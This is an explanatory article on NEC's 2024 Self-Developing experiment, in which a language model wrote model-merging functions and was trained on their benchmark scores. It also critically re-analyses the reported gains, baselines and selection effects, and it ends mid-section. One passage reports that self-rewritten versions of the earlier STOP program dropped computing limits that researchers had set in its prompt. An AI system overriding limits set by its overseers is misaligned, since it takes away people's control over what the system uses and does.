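# Self-Developing: the 2024 experiment in which a language model wrote algorithms to improve itself

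## Model merging and self-improving models before October 2024

Self-Developing is a method in which a language model writes algorithms to improve itself. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024), researchers at the Japanese technology company NEC, introduced it in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* Their 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python functions for combining itself with related models, and they then trained it on which functions had given the best scores in mathematics. The result drew interest because the model had no help from a stronger one such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and because earlier projects of this kind had not trained the model that wrote the algorithms.

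### Model merging

The behaviour of a language model depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a general base model once, at great expense, and then fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material, such as mathematics problems or computer code. Popular base models have many fine-tuned versions, each good at something different. Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one model without further training. When the models have the same shape and the method averages or adds their weights, the merged model is the same size as each original and takes no more computation to run.

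Averaging two networks that started from different random weights can fail because they may store the same skill in different places, so the average mixes unrelated numbers. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which merging ruined the accuracy of networks trained entirely separately but preserved it for networks that shared part of their training. The models that NEC merged all descend from Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, so they have all of its training in common.

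The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. *Model soups* (2022) reported that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often beats the usual practice of picking the best one. *Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) measured the effect for an image classifier. A single fine-tuned copy scored 79.7% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, while an average of two copies scored 80.2% and an average of fifty scored 80.6%. But the copies were all trained on the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training, so averaging mostly cancelled noise. Merging models with different skills is harder, because their fine-tuning may have changed the same weight in opposite directions.

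For that case researchers work with the changes and not the weights themselves. A task vector is the list of differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights of the model it started from. Task Arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a chosen number, its coefficient, and adds the results to the base model:

merged model = base + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2) + …

In a simplified example, a base model and two candidate models, A and B, each have only three weights. The candidates are merged into the base with coefficients of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. NEC calls the base the seed model because it is the model to be improved.

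| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Candidate A | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Candidate B | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task vector A (A minus seed) | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Task vector B (B minus seed) | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 × A + 0.2 × B | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Merged model | 2.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

Multiplying this out gives a weighted average of 60% candidate A, 20% candidate B and 20% seed model. Task vectors usually measure the distance from the pre-trained base, but in the NEC experiment Ishibashi and colleagues measured it from their seed model, openchat-3.5-1210, a fine-tuned descendant of Mistral-7B. Larger coefficients on the candidates therefore leave less of what the seed model had learned in its own fine-tuning.

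A sum of changes can preserve several skills at once. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute this to weight disentanglement, which means that moving the weights in one direction changes the model's behaviour on one task and mostly leaves its behaviour on the others alone. The separation is imperfect. In the third column of the table, the candidates' changes conflict, and the merged model ends up with a small change that suits neither.

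TIES merging, Yadav and colleagues' method, sets the small changes in each task vector to zero, chooses the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the third column, it would keep B's +0.4 and drop A's −0.3. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest fifth of their changes performed about as well as models that kept them all.

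Model Stock averages a few fine-tuned models, then moves each layer of the average back toward the pre-trained weights by an amount that depends on the angle between the models' changes from those weights. For two models at an angle θ, the average gets a share of 2cos θ / (1 + cos θ) and the pre-trained weights get the rest. The average's share is two thirds at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, where only the pre-trained weights remain. Jang and colleagues derived this rule from copies of one model that differed only in their random seeds. NEC's candidates had learned from different datasets, so they were considerably further from the case the rule was designed for.

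The coefficients matter as much as the method. On one image model, Yadav and colleagues found that Task Arithmetic with its recommended coefficient of 0.4 scored 60.4%, worse than a plain average at 65.8%. Tuning the coefficient on a validation set raised the score to 70.1%, and TIES with the same tuning reached 73.6%. Separate specialist models, one per task, averaged 90.5%, still far above the merged models. Comparisons of merging methods therefore need to account for how thoroughly each method's settings were tuned.

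Doing that search by hand is tedious. Sakana AI (2024), a Japanese company, called merging a "black art" that relied on intuition, and automated it in March 2024 with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm generates many merging recipes, scores the resulting models, breeds new recipes from the best, and repeats. The recipes could vary the mixing proportions of the weights or string together layers from different models. The company merged a Japanese language model with two mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel, and after 100 to 150 generations had a model that solved mathematics problems in Japanese far better than any of the three. NEC later used models from both mathematics families. In Sakana AI's search, people chose the kinds of recipe in advance and the algorithm filled in the details, whereas a language model that writes merging functions as code can propose operations that nobody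 specified beforehand.

### Training on preferences

To train a model to write better functions, the NEC team used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to turn the functions' scores into weight updates. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to train on human feedback. The older procedure collects people's judgements of which of two answers is better, trains a separate reward model to predict them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high predicted reward. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model using pairs of outputs to the same prompt, so that the preferred output becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with a frozen copy from before the training.

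For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(βρ). The term ρ is the log of the factor by which the preferred output's probability has changed since training began, minus the same figure for the rejected output. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start, ρ is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly produce larger corrections.

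A test score can replace a human judge in this formula, and NEC used one to decide which output in a pair was better. DPO in this form therefore learns only from the order within a pair, so a merging function that beats another by thirty points counts the same as one that wins by a single point.

### GSM8k and MATH

The scores came from two sets of mathematics problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8k, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one of them, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the solver has to work out how many are left. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and the difficulty for a model is completing all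 the steps without a mistake.

MATH is a much harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. A few university students tried 20 of them; one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the full test.

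A computer marks MATH by extracting the final answer from a box that the model is supposed to put around it, standardizing the notation and checking for an exact match. This marking is objective and takes little effort, but a model that solves a problem can get no credit if it presents the answer in an unexpected form. A very low score may therefore reflect weak mathematics, a formatting habit, or both. The two benchmarks were common choices for research on self-improvement in 2024. Dataset builders have since moved on to research-level mathematics. For example, *CrowdMath* (2026) collects mathematicians' discussions of open problems.

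### From Good's argument to programs that rewrite themselves

The idea behind the NEC experiment is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected all later machines to come from ultraintelligent designers. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Good's argument supports the possibility of another round of improvement, but it does not establish how much each round would add.

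Schmidhuber (2003) formalized the idea mathematically in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that contains a description of its own code, hardware and goal, and a routine that searches for proofs. When the routine proves that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code as it is, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code unchanged would allow the search to continue, so the proof also establishes that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a superior one.

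The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. That rules out most of what happens in machine learning, since nobody can prove beforehand that a given change to a network's weights will raise its score on word problems. Work with language models has replaced proof with testing, keeping a change if it raises the measured score. This is far more practical, but a good score on one set of problems doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

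Much of this newer work trains models on their own outputs. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples from 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers and is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. A variant doesn't need known answers and instead uses the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. People designed the training procedure in both cases.

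STOP has GPT-4 rewrite part of the procedure for improving code. It begins with a short program, the seed improver, that asks GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. The program is then run on its own source code, and each new version is scored by how well it improves code for other tasks. GPT-4 rewrote the program to use more elaborate search strategies, and average performance on a difficult pattern-finding puzzle rose over the first three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues also ran the original program and one improved version on five new tasks, giving both the same starting solutions. On 3-SAT, a class of logic problems, the score rose from 21.2% with the original to 75.1% with the improved version. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which involves placing facilities at locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

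In STOP, later versions of the program dropped limits on computing use that the researchers had written into its prompt. Performance got worse over successive rounds with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both weaker models than GPT-4. The paper calls STOP "not full recursive self-improvement" because GPT-4's weights never changed.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) came closer to the training process in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, where they asked GPT-4 to invent replacements for the DPO training formula. They showed GPT-4 existing formulas with their scores, and it wrote a new one as code. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new formula, measured the result on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and gave GPT-4 the score before its next attempt. After about 100 formulas, several had scored slightly higher than DPO's 7.89 out of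 10. The highest, at 7.98, then did slightly worse than DPO on a different conversation test, winning 10.7% of comparisons against GPT-4 where DPO had won 11.2%. DiscoPOP, the formula that Lu and colleagues singled out, had scored 7.92 in the search but won 13.2% on the second test. With differences this small, the top score in a search may be partly due to luck.

Ishibashi and colleagues argued that this line of work had two limitations: the model generating the algorithms did not itself improve, and the work depended on a powerful outside model. GPT-4's prompt included its earlier attempts, but they were not used to train it. The second criticism applies well to the work of Lu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote formulas for a much smaller model. It applies less well to STOP, in which GPT-4 wrote programs that called GPT-4. But with Mixtral, a model several times the size of NEC's, STOP's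 attempts at self-improvement had made results worse, so there was little reason to expect that a 7-billion-parameter model could write useful improvement algorithms on its own.

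## The 2024 experiment: method and reported gains

Ishibashi and colleagues made the job small enough for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model had to write one short Python function, in a fixed format, that combined the task vectors of three candidate models into one. The method could work even if most attempts failed, because the researchers could generate thousands of them, score the ones that ran, and train the model on the difference between the best and the worst.

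The experiment tested only merging functions, but the paper defines Self-Developing more broadly. A "model-improving algorithm" can be any Python code that takes a model and returns one that should be better. One example in the paper is code that adds random vectors to the weights.

### The search loop

The researchers picked openchat-3.5-1210 as the seed model for its ability to write code. They chose three other descendants of Mistral-7B as candidates: Abel-7B-002, which is strong at mathematics; OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose training included a lot of code; and SciPhi-Mistral-7B-32k, which specializes in science.

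The search starts with a copy of the seed model, which the paper calls the algorithm factory. The copy writes the merging functions, while the original stays as it is and serves as the base for every merge. If *a* is a function that the factory has written, and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the candidates' task vectors, then the merged model M is the seed model M₀ plus whatever the function returns:

M = M₀ + a(τ₁, τ₂, τ₃)

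Task Arithmetic is the special case in which *a* is a sum with fixed coefficients. A Python function can also compare the vectors with each other, treat each weight differently, or ignore a candidate.

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. The algorithm factory writes 3,000 functions in response to the same prompt.
2. A filter discards duplicates, outputs that contain no function, code that does not run and code that takes too long. Typically 100 to 300 functions survive.
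3. Each surviving function combines the candidates' task vectors in the MLP layers, the blocks of the network that process each token (a word or part of a word) on its own. Adding the result to the seed model gives a merged model.
4. Each merged model attempts the problems in the development set, and its score becomes the score of the function that made it.
5. DPO trains the factory on pairs of functions, with the preferred one from the top 3% and the rejected one from the bottom 10%.

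The trained factory then writes the next 3,000 functions. After three rounds it had written 9,000, of which roughly 300 to 900 were usable.

The training data in step 5 came from very few functions. If 200 survive a round, the top 3% is six functions and the bottom 10% is twenty, which allows at most 120 pairs. The functions in between were not used. In the second and third rounds, the researchers also added the best three functions from earlier rounds to the preferred side so that the factory would keep learning from them.

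They trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They capped each round of training at 5,000 steps and set β, the DPO setting that keeps a model close to its frozen copy, to 0.01. This value is a tenth of the one in the worked example above and constrains the model only loosely.

The researchers also lowered the sampling temperature from round to round. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token: a high temperature gives more varied output, and a low one gives more predictable output. In round *t* it was

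T = 1.2 / (1 + 0.2 × (t − 1))

which gives 1.2, 1.0 and about 0.86. The idea was to explore widely at first and then search near the functions that had already worked.

In a side experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues found modest support for this choice by comparing starting temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, each with and without the gradual reduction. At 0.2 the factory repeated itself more. At 0.7 it wrote the most working functions in the first round, but the number dropped sharply afterwards. At 1.2 it wrote fewer at first but kept producing a relatively high number in the later rounds. With a fixed temperature, the share of code that would not run tended to grow over the rounds. Reducing the temperature lowered that share but produced more duplicates, so the number of working functions rose only slightly.

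Every function in every round merged the candidate models into the original seed model. Only the factory's training and a few of its best functions carried over from one round to the next. No merged model, even one that had become better at mathematics, wrote functions or served as the starting point for the next round.

### What people supplied

People chose the candidate models, expecting models trained on mathematics and science to help the seed model with mathematics, and wrote a detailed prompt. The claim in the paper's introduction that the algorithms were invented "without the use of human expertise" is therefore too strong.

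The prompt begins with the goal of merging several models into a better one. It then names the three candidates and describes what each is good at, so the factory could read, for example, that Abel performs strongly on GSM8k and MATH. Next comes a list of operations to consider combining:

- weighted averages, geometric means, harmonic means and medians
- the larger or smaller of the values at each position, and the product of the values at each position
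- matrix factorization, which breaks a table of numbers into simpler ones
- cosine similarity and two measures of the distance between vectors

The factory receives a complete worked example after the list. The example function starts with the first task vector and adds the others one at a time, each multiplied by a number that depends on the lengths of the two vectors being combined. The number is 1 if the vectors are equally long, so the function just adds them. It is 1.5 if the new vector is twice as long as the current one.

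The example showed the factory the required function name, inputs and output. A 7-billion-parameter model needed this help, since even with the example, at least nine in ten of its outputs were duplicates or failed to give a working function. The researchers ended the prompt partway through a second example, just after a comment introducing new merging strategies, so that the factory would describe a strategy before writing code for it.

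The list of operations seems to have shaped what the factory wrote. Ishibashi and colleagues counted the words in the first round's strategy descriptions and found "similarity" 285 times, "distance" 262 times and "mean" 217 times, all of which appear in some form in the prompt. They present the count as evidence of diversity, and the factory did use ideas that were not on the list, from statistics, clustering and image processing. One function treated the vectors as sets and measured their overlap. But the researchers acknowledge that models made with the more unusual methods did not score highly.

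The search could rank functions only because people had also supplied the answers to the GSM8k and MATH problems, which let a computer mark hundreds of merged models without anyone reading their work. Nobody judged the functions themselves, and no stronger model wrote or graded anything during the search. The factory's prompt contained no scores, unlike GPT-4's in the work of Lu and colleagues, and it never changed, so anything the factory learned between rounds had to come from changes to its weights.

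### Scores with the original candidates

The researchers split the official test problems of each benchmark into a development set and a test set. For GSM8k, they used 100 problems for development and 1,220 for testing. For MATH, they used 600 for development and 4,400 for testing, taking 100 development problems from each of six subsets, although the benchmark covers seven subjects. During the search, they scored merged models only on the development sets. After all three rounds, they ran the 15 models with the highest development scores on the test set.

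Each prompt contained five solved examples followed by the question. The model answered once, always choosing the most probable next token, and its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the answer key.

For comparison, the researchers merged the same candidates with three human-designed methods, Task Arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock. They tuned the first two by trying all 27 combinations of 20%, 40% and 60% for the three candidates, then used the test set to evaluate the combination with the best development score. Because the lowest setting was 20%, every merge included all three candidates. Model Stock calculates its own proportions.

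| Model or method | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model (openchat-3.5-1210) | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| Abel-7B-002 | 64.8% | 3.7% |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 1.7% |
| SciPhi-Mistral-7B-32k | 56.5% | 1.0% |
| Task Arithmetic | 71.9% | 8.5% |
| TIES | 71.8% | 8.4% |
| Model Stock | 39.5% | 6.1% |
| Best discovered function | 76.1% | 8.5% |

The two scores in the last row belong to different functions, one from a search on GSM8k problems and one from a search on MATH problems.

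On GSM8k, the best discovered function raised the seed model's score by 6.0 percentage points, or about 73 more problems solved out of 1,220. Task Arithmetic, the best human-designed method, raised it by 1.8 points. The discovered function's reported advantage is therefore 4.2 points, or about 51 problems. The abstract gives 4.3, which matches the gap to TIES. The second- and third-best functions scored 76.1% and 76.0%, so the result did not depend on a single function. However, the table shows the best three of 15 models on the test set, while Task Arithmetic had one entry.

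The MATH result is much weaker evidence for the value of discovering new algorithms. The score rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the merged model beat every model that went into it, but Task Arithmetic, an existing method with 27 settings to try, also reached 8.5%. The paper fairly calls its best MATH model "comparable" to Task Arithmetic, but its broader claim that the discovered algorithms consistently outperform human-designed ones is true only of GSM8k.

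Model Stock scored 17 points below the weakest candidate on GSM8k. Its rule does not suit candidates with such different training, so it is a weak baseline here, and the comparisons that matter are with Task Arithmetic and TIES.

### Reusing the functions on other models

Ishibashi and colleagues tested whether the top 15 functions also worked for models outside the search, since a function that worked only for the three original candidates would be little more than an elaborate way of tuning a merge. They kept the seed model, replaced the candidates with WizardMath-7B-V1.1, Starling-LM-7B-alpha and BioMistral-7B, and applied the functions unchanged.

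The researchers first tested Task Arithmetic on the new candidates with its 15 best settings from the original search, and most of its GSM8k scores fell. Many of the discovered functions scored higher than before, and the best one from the original search rose from 76.05% to 78.75%. The researchers then gave Task Arithmetic an advantage by searching all its settings again for the new candidates, while leaving the discovered functions unchanged.

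| Model or method | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model (openchat-3.5-1210) | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 57.4% | 0.03% |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 75.5% | 0.1% |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Task Arithmetic, tuned again | 71.4% | 1.2% |
| Best discovered function, unchanged | 78.8% | 2.5% |

This is the source of the paper's most quoted number, the "7.4% performance gain on out-of-domain models" in the abstract in the conference proceedings. The 7.4 is the difference in percentage points between 78.8% and 71.4%, the score of the re-tuned Task Arithmetic. Compared with Starling, the best single model in the table, the gain is 3.3 points. The smaller figure would matter more to anyone who already had Starling, because Task Arithmetic made a worse model than Starling alone.

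"Out-of-domain" also has a narrow meaning here. The new candidates had to be fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, like the old ones, because the method subtracts and adds weights position by position. The seed model and the two benchmarks stayed the same. The test shows that some functions carried over to other close relatives of the seed model. The experiment did not test whether they would work in another family of models or on another subject.

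On MATH, the best unchanged function scored about twice as high as Task Arithmetic, a difference of about 57 problems out of 4,400. Both scores are far below the 8.5% possible with the original candidates.

### The case for the method

The strongest point in the method's favour is that a model with only 7 billion parameters wrote code that beat tuned versions of two published merging methods on GSM8k, with no help from GPT-4 during the search. STOP had failed with models weaker than GPT-4. To overcome this, the NEC team trained the model that wrote the code, and the share of high-scoring functions grew over the three rounds.

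Another advantage of Self-Developing is that it produces a Python function, usually with comments, that other people can read, rewrite as an equation, and run on their own models. An evolutionary search over mixing proportions produces a list of numbers that suit one set of models. If the function works as written, people who use it avoid the search that Task Arithmetic needs for each new set of candidates.

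Ishibashi and colleagues also hope that a search over code will find methods no human would have thought of, and they compare this with Move 37, a move DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. The GSM8k scores support the more practical claim that such a search can beat a search over 27 settings. Assessing the comparison with Move 37 would require examining what the winning functions do, because test scores don't show this.

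The researchers acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, which they attribute to limited computing resources, and they suggest language understanding and code generation as next steps. The missing test of code matters most for self-improvement. The factory must write Python to be useful, and merging other models into the seed model might have damaged its ability to write code while raising its mathematics score. Such damage would not affect the search as long as the merged models write no functions, but it would matter a great deal in a version of the loop where they did.

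### From the 2024 preprint to the conference paper

The main scores are the same in the October 2024 version and the June 2025 revision, but the presentation changed. The original title was just the question of whether language models can invent algorithms to improve themselves. When Ishibashi and colleagues published the paper in April 2025 at NAACL, a major conference on language technology, it had the subtitle *Algorithm Discovery for Recursive Self-Improvement through Reinforcement Learning*. The conference's online archive holds both an original and a revised version.

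The subtitle uses both "reinforcement learning" and "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Rafailov and colleagues had presented DPO as a way to avoid reinforcement learning, although the NEC loop loosely resembles it because measured scores determine which outputs become more likely. "Recursive self-improvement" fits the factory better than the merged models. The factory got better at writing merging functions through a training procedure that people had designed, but the models those functions produced had no part in writing later functions.

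The abstract in the proceedings is more modest in one respect, because it describes the work as focusing on merging, one of many possible ways to improve a model. The June 2025 revision makes a stronger claim of novelty, presenting the work as the first of its kind. STOP and the work of Lu and colleagues came earlier, so the new element was training the algorithm factory.

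## What the published algorithms compute and how far the gains hold

Ishibashi and colleagues printed the code of sixteen discovered functions. Functions A to H came from the search on GSM8k problems, and I to P from the search on MATH problems. The code is short enough to simplify by hand, although the paper attempts this only for A and doesn't extend it to three models. The algebra below follows from the printed code. The best functions are very close to weighted sums, which Task Arithmetic already computes.

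### Algorithm A

Algorithm A shares the highest GSM8k score from the original search. It starts with the first task vector, τ₁, and merges the other two into it one at a time. Each merge takes half of the running result and adds half of an average of the new vector's entries. In the MLP layers a task vector is a table of numbers, and the code takes one average for each row. If r₂ and r₃ are the row averages of τ₂ and τ₃, the two merges give

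after τ₂: 0.5τ₁ + 0.5r₂

after τ₃: 0.5(0.5τ₁ + 0.5r₂) + 0.5r₃ = 0.25τ₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃

Algorithm A reduces each row of τ₂ and τ₃ to its average, which is probably tiny. Fine-tuning raises some weights and lowers others, so the changes in a row of thousands of entries mostly cancel. For example, a row with changes of 0.003, −0.002, 0.001 and −0.002 has an average of zero, so averaging would erase all four changes. If the row averages are all close to zero, algorithm A does almost nothing except add a quarter of one model's task vector to the seed model.

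That model is Abel, the mathematics specialist, which comes first in the factory's prompt. Adding a quarter of the difference between Abel and the seed model to the seed model gives a weighted average of 75% seed and 25% Abel.

The comment at the top of the function describes a hybrid of "element-wise multiplication and average", but the code never multiplies one vector by another. The averaging also looks like a mistake. Merging methods normally average the same weight across several models, whereas A averages neighbouring weights within one model. Nothing in the code suggests that discarding two of the three candidates was intentional. A search that keeps whatever scores well can also keep bugs that happen to improve the score.

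### The other high-scoring functions

Algorithm B does the same as A with column averages in place of row averages. Algorithm C has no averages of this kind. It simplifies to

0.25τ₁ × (1 + τ₂) × (1 + τ₃)

with the multiplication done separately at each position. If the entries of τ₂ and τ₃ are around 0.001, each bracket is within about 0.1% of 1, which again leaves a quarter of τ₁. Algorithm D adds column averages of products, which are smaller still. Its code also sets mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then calls the merging step in a way that ignores them and uses 0.5 for both.

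The table gives the simplified forms, which omit terms that should be near zero, and the test scores that Ishibashi and colleagues reported for the original and new candidates.

| Function | Approximate sum added to the seed model | GSM8k, original | MATH, original | GSM8k, new | MATH, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25τ₁ | 76.05% | 2.01% | 78.75% | 1.72% |
| B | 0.25τ₁ | 76.05% | 1.99% | 78.75% | 1.63% |
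| C | 0.25τ₁ | 75.96% | 1.82% | 78.75% | 1.67% |
| D | 0.25τ₁ | 75.96% | 1.82% | 78.84% | 1.70% |
| F | 0.42τ₁ | 75.31% | 5.10% | 77.03% | 0.26% |
| G | 0.25τ₁ + 0.25τ₂ | 74.82% | 7.96% | 78.10% | 0.36% |
| I | 0.39τ₁ + 0.39τ₂ + 0.23τ₃ | 69.48% | 8.50% | 69.48% | 0.08% |
| J | 0.5τ₁ + 0.5τ₂ | 70.30% | 8.41% | 78.10% | 0.06% |
| K | 0.5τ₁ + 0.5τ₂ | 70.30% | 8.41% | 78.10% | 0.06% |

The scores fit the algebra, since A and B differ from C and D by a single problem on GSM8k with the original candidates. (The percentages match a test set of 1,219 problems, though the paper's text gives 1,220.) C has no row or column averages, so its nearly identical score is good evidence that the averages in A and B hardly matter. The top three GSM8k functions, A, B and C, are therefore essentially one merge written in three ways, and their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result.

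J and K reduce exactly to plain averages. J's comments describe grouping similar models and using machine learning to set the merging factors, but the function takes a plain average "for brevity". K's comments mention matrix factorization with domain knowledge, but the code averages the first two vectors and skips the third. The two functions have the same score in every column.

Algorithm I, the best on MATH, averages the first two vectors and then moves 22.5% of the way towards the third. The resulting coefficients are close to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After generating thousands of functions, Self-Developing had arrived close to a combination that the Task Arithmetic search also tried, so it is not surprising that the two methods tie on MATH.

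### Settings that the baseline left out

Ishibashi and colleagues' search for the best Task Arithmetic baseline included every candidate model at 20% or more, so it could not reproduce algorithm A, which in effect uses 25% of Abel and 0% of the others. Allowing 0% would have raised the number of useful combinations from 27 to 63, including one that used only Abel, at 20%. The paper reports no such run, so the 4.2-point lead on GSM8k may come largely from the baseline's lack of a 0% setting. The researchers also don't specify whether they applied the baseline only to the MLP layers, as they did with the discovered functions.

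The gap probably mattered more in the test with new candidates. One of them, BioMistral, scored 0.0% on GSM8k, yet every Task Arithmetic merge had to include at least 20% of it. Several of the discovered functions don't use the third vector they receive, which was BioMistral's if the researchers supplied the new candidates in the order of their results table.

Judging by the scores, much of the 7.4-point lead over Task Arithmetic probably came from leaving out BioMistral, the source of the third vector. Functions A to G, J and K leave that vector out or reduce it to averages near zero, and they scored between 76.8% and 78.8% on GSM8k with the new candidates. Functions I and L to P all give it some weight, and they scored between 53.4% and 69.5%. The remaining function, H, scored 74.7%.

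In most of these functions, whether a model is left out depends only on its place in the list. Algorithm A keeps the first candidate without measuring which one is useful. If BioMistral had come first, A would have added a quarter of BioMistral's task vector and almost nothing from WizardMath or Starling. Running the same functions with the candidates in a different order would be an easy test of how well the functions transfer.

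Nobody told the factory to leave candidates out. Its open-ended search over code reached that setting, which the grid's designers had omitted, and anyone using the merged model benefits regardless of how the setting was found. This is a real advantage over a badly chosen grid, but adding a zero to the grid is easy, and an evolutionary search over mixing proportions, such as Sakana AI's, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

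The search found a better merge for GSM8k than the baseline did, but the evidence that it found a new kind of merging is much weaker. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the advantage to strategies "beyond simple weight optimization", but their best functions reduce almost entirely to simple weights. This makes them a poor example for the comparison with AlphaGo's Move 37.

### The more inventive functions

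Some lower-scoring functions look more original, and the paper presents the one that treats task vectors as sets as an example of creativity. It measures their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the size of the shared part by the size of the combined set. Before doing so, the code passes every entry through the function σ, which turns zero into 0.5. Task-vector entries are all close to zero, so they all become roughly 0.5, and the code's version of the index comes out at about 0.25 for almost any pair of models. The whole function then reduces to approximately

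0.25τ₁ + 0.09τ₂ + 0.18τ₃

Another example, from the third round, combines an average with the larger and smaller values at each position, and adjusts the proportions using a custom measure of distance. Two parts of that measure nearly cancel, so it changes by only 0.2 between vectors pointing the same way and vectors pointing in opposite directions, and the proportions barely depend on the models. The larger and smaller values get almost equal weight, and adding them gives the sum of the two original values, so this function is also close to a weighted sum, with coefficients of about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.08.

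A few functions do something that fixed coefficients cannot. One from the first round merges vectors *x* and *y* into

0.5x + 0.5y + 0.16|x − y|

so it pushes a weight upwards wherever the two models disagree, whichever of them has the larger value. There is no obvious reason why that should help, and its reported GSM8k score was 71.3%. Algorithm O has a more sensible design. It sets each coefficient from the cosine similarity between a candidate's task vector and the merge so far, so the coefficients change with the models. O scored 7.48% on MATH with the original candidates, below the simpler I, J and K. With the new candidates its 2.40% was the highest MATH score among the sixteen functions, which gives some support to the idea that adaptive functions transfer better.

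### Sampling error and selection

A model that can solve 70% of problems like those in GSM8k will usually score a little above or below 70% on a given sample by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a true success rate *p* and *n* problems. At 70%, it is 4.6 percentage points for the 100 development problems and 1.3 points for the 1,220 test problems.

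The development set could therefore rank hundreds of functions only roughly. The paper also reports GSM8k development scores of 71.3% and 73.6% for two functions. Scores on 100 problems would be whole percentages, so those two figures must come from a larger set.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculated this effect for a "null loop", a search in which no proposal is better than the starting system. They assumed that the scoring errors were independent and followed a bell curve. With 99 proposals and the starting system, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard errors above the true level. On NEC's development set that would be 11.5 points, so a search that had improved nothing could appear to raise a model from 70% to over 81%. The expected gain is zero on problems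 that weren't used in the selection.

Chen and colleagues treat this as a reference point because errors in real searches are rarely independent. The NEC models all answered the same 100 problems, and many were probably near-copies of one another, so the inflation was likely smaller. More importantly, the reported gains come from the separate test set. If a function had scored highest in the search by luck alone, its test score would have fallen back towards the seed model's, but the best functions stayed about six points above it.

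The separate test set does not entirely remove selection bias, because the researchers tested 15 functions and listed the three with the highest test scores. If 15 equally good models had independent errors, the highest score would be about 1.7 standard errors, or two points, above their true level. The actual bias is probably smaller, since A to D are almost the same model. Even H, the lowest-scoring of the eight published GSM8k functions at 74.5%, beat Task Arithmetic's 71.9%.

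The comparison put Task Arithmetic at a disadvantage. The researchers ran only one of its settings on the main test, and each development score had an error of over four points, so they could easily have passed over a better setting.

If the two test scores had independent errors, a gap of 4.2 points would be about 2.4 standard errors, which chance would produce roughly 2% of the time. The models answered the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise, but the paper doesn't include those results. The 7.4-point gap with the new candidates is more than four standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.3-point gap over Starling alone is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline even before allowing for the choice of the best function from 15. Sampling error is a minor problem for the main GSM8k result, and the restricted baseline is a bigger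 one.

### Mathematics or answer format

Another problem is that Ishibashi and colleagues measured a MATH score of 0.5% for the seed model, while its developer, OpenChat, reports 28.9%. The 0.5% is lower than Hendrycks and colleagues found for any of the language models they tested in 2021. Ishibashi and colleagues also measured only 0.03% for WizardMath, a model built for mathematics.

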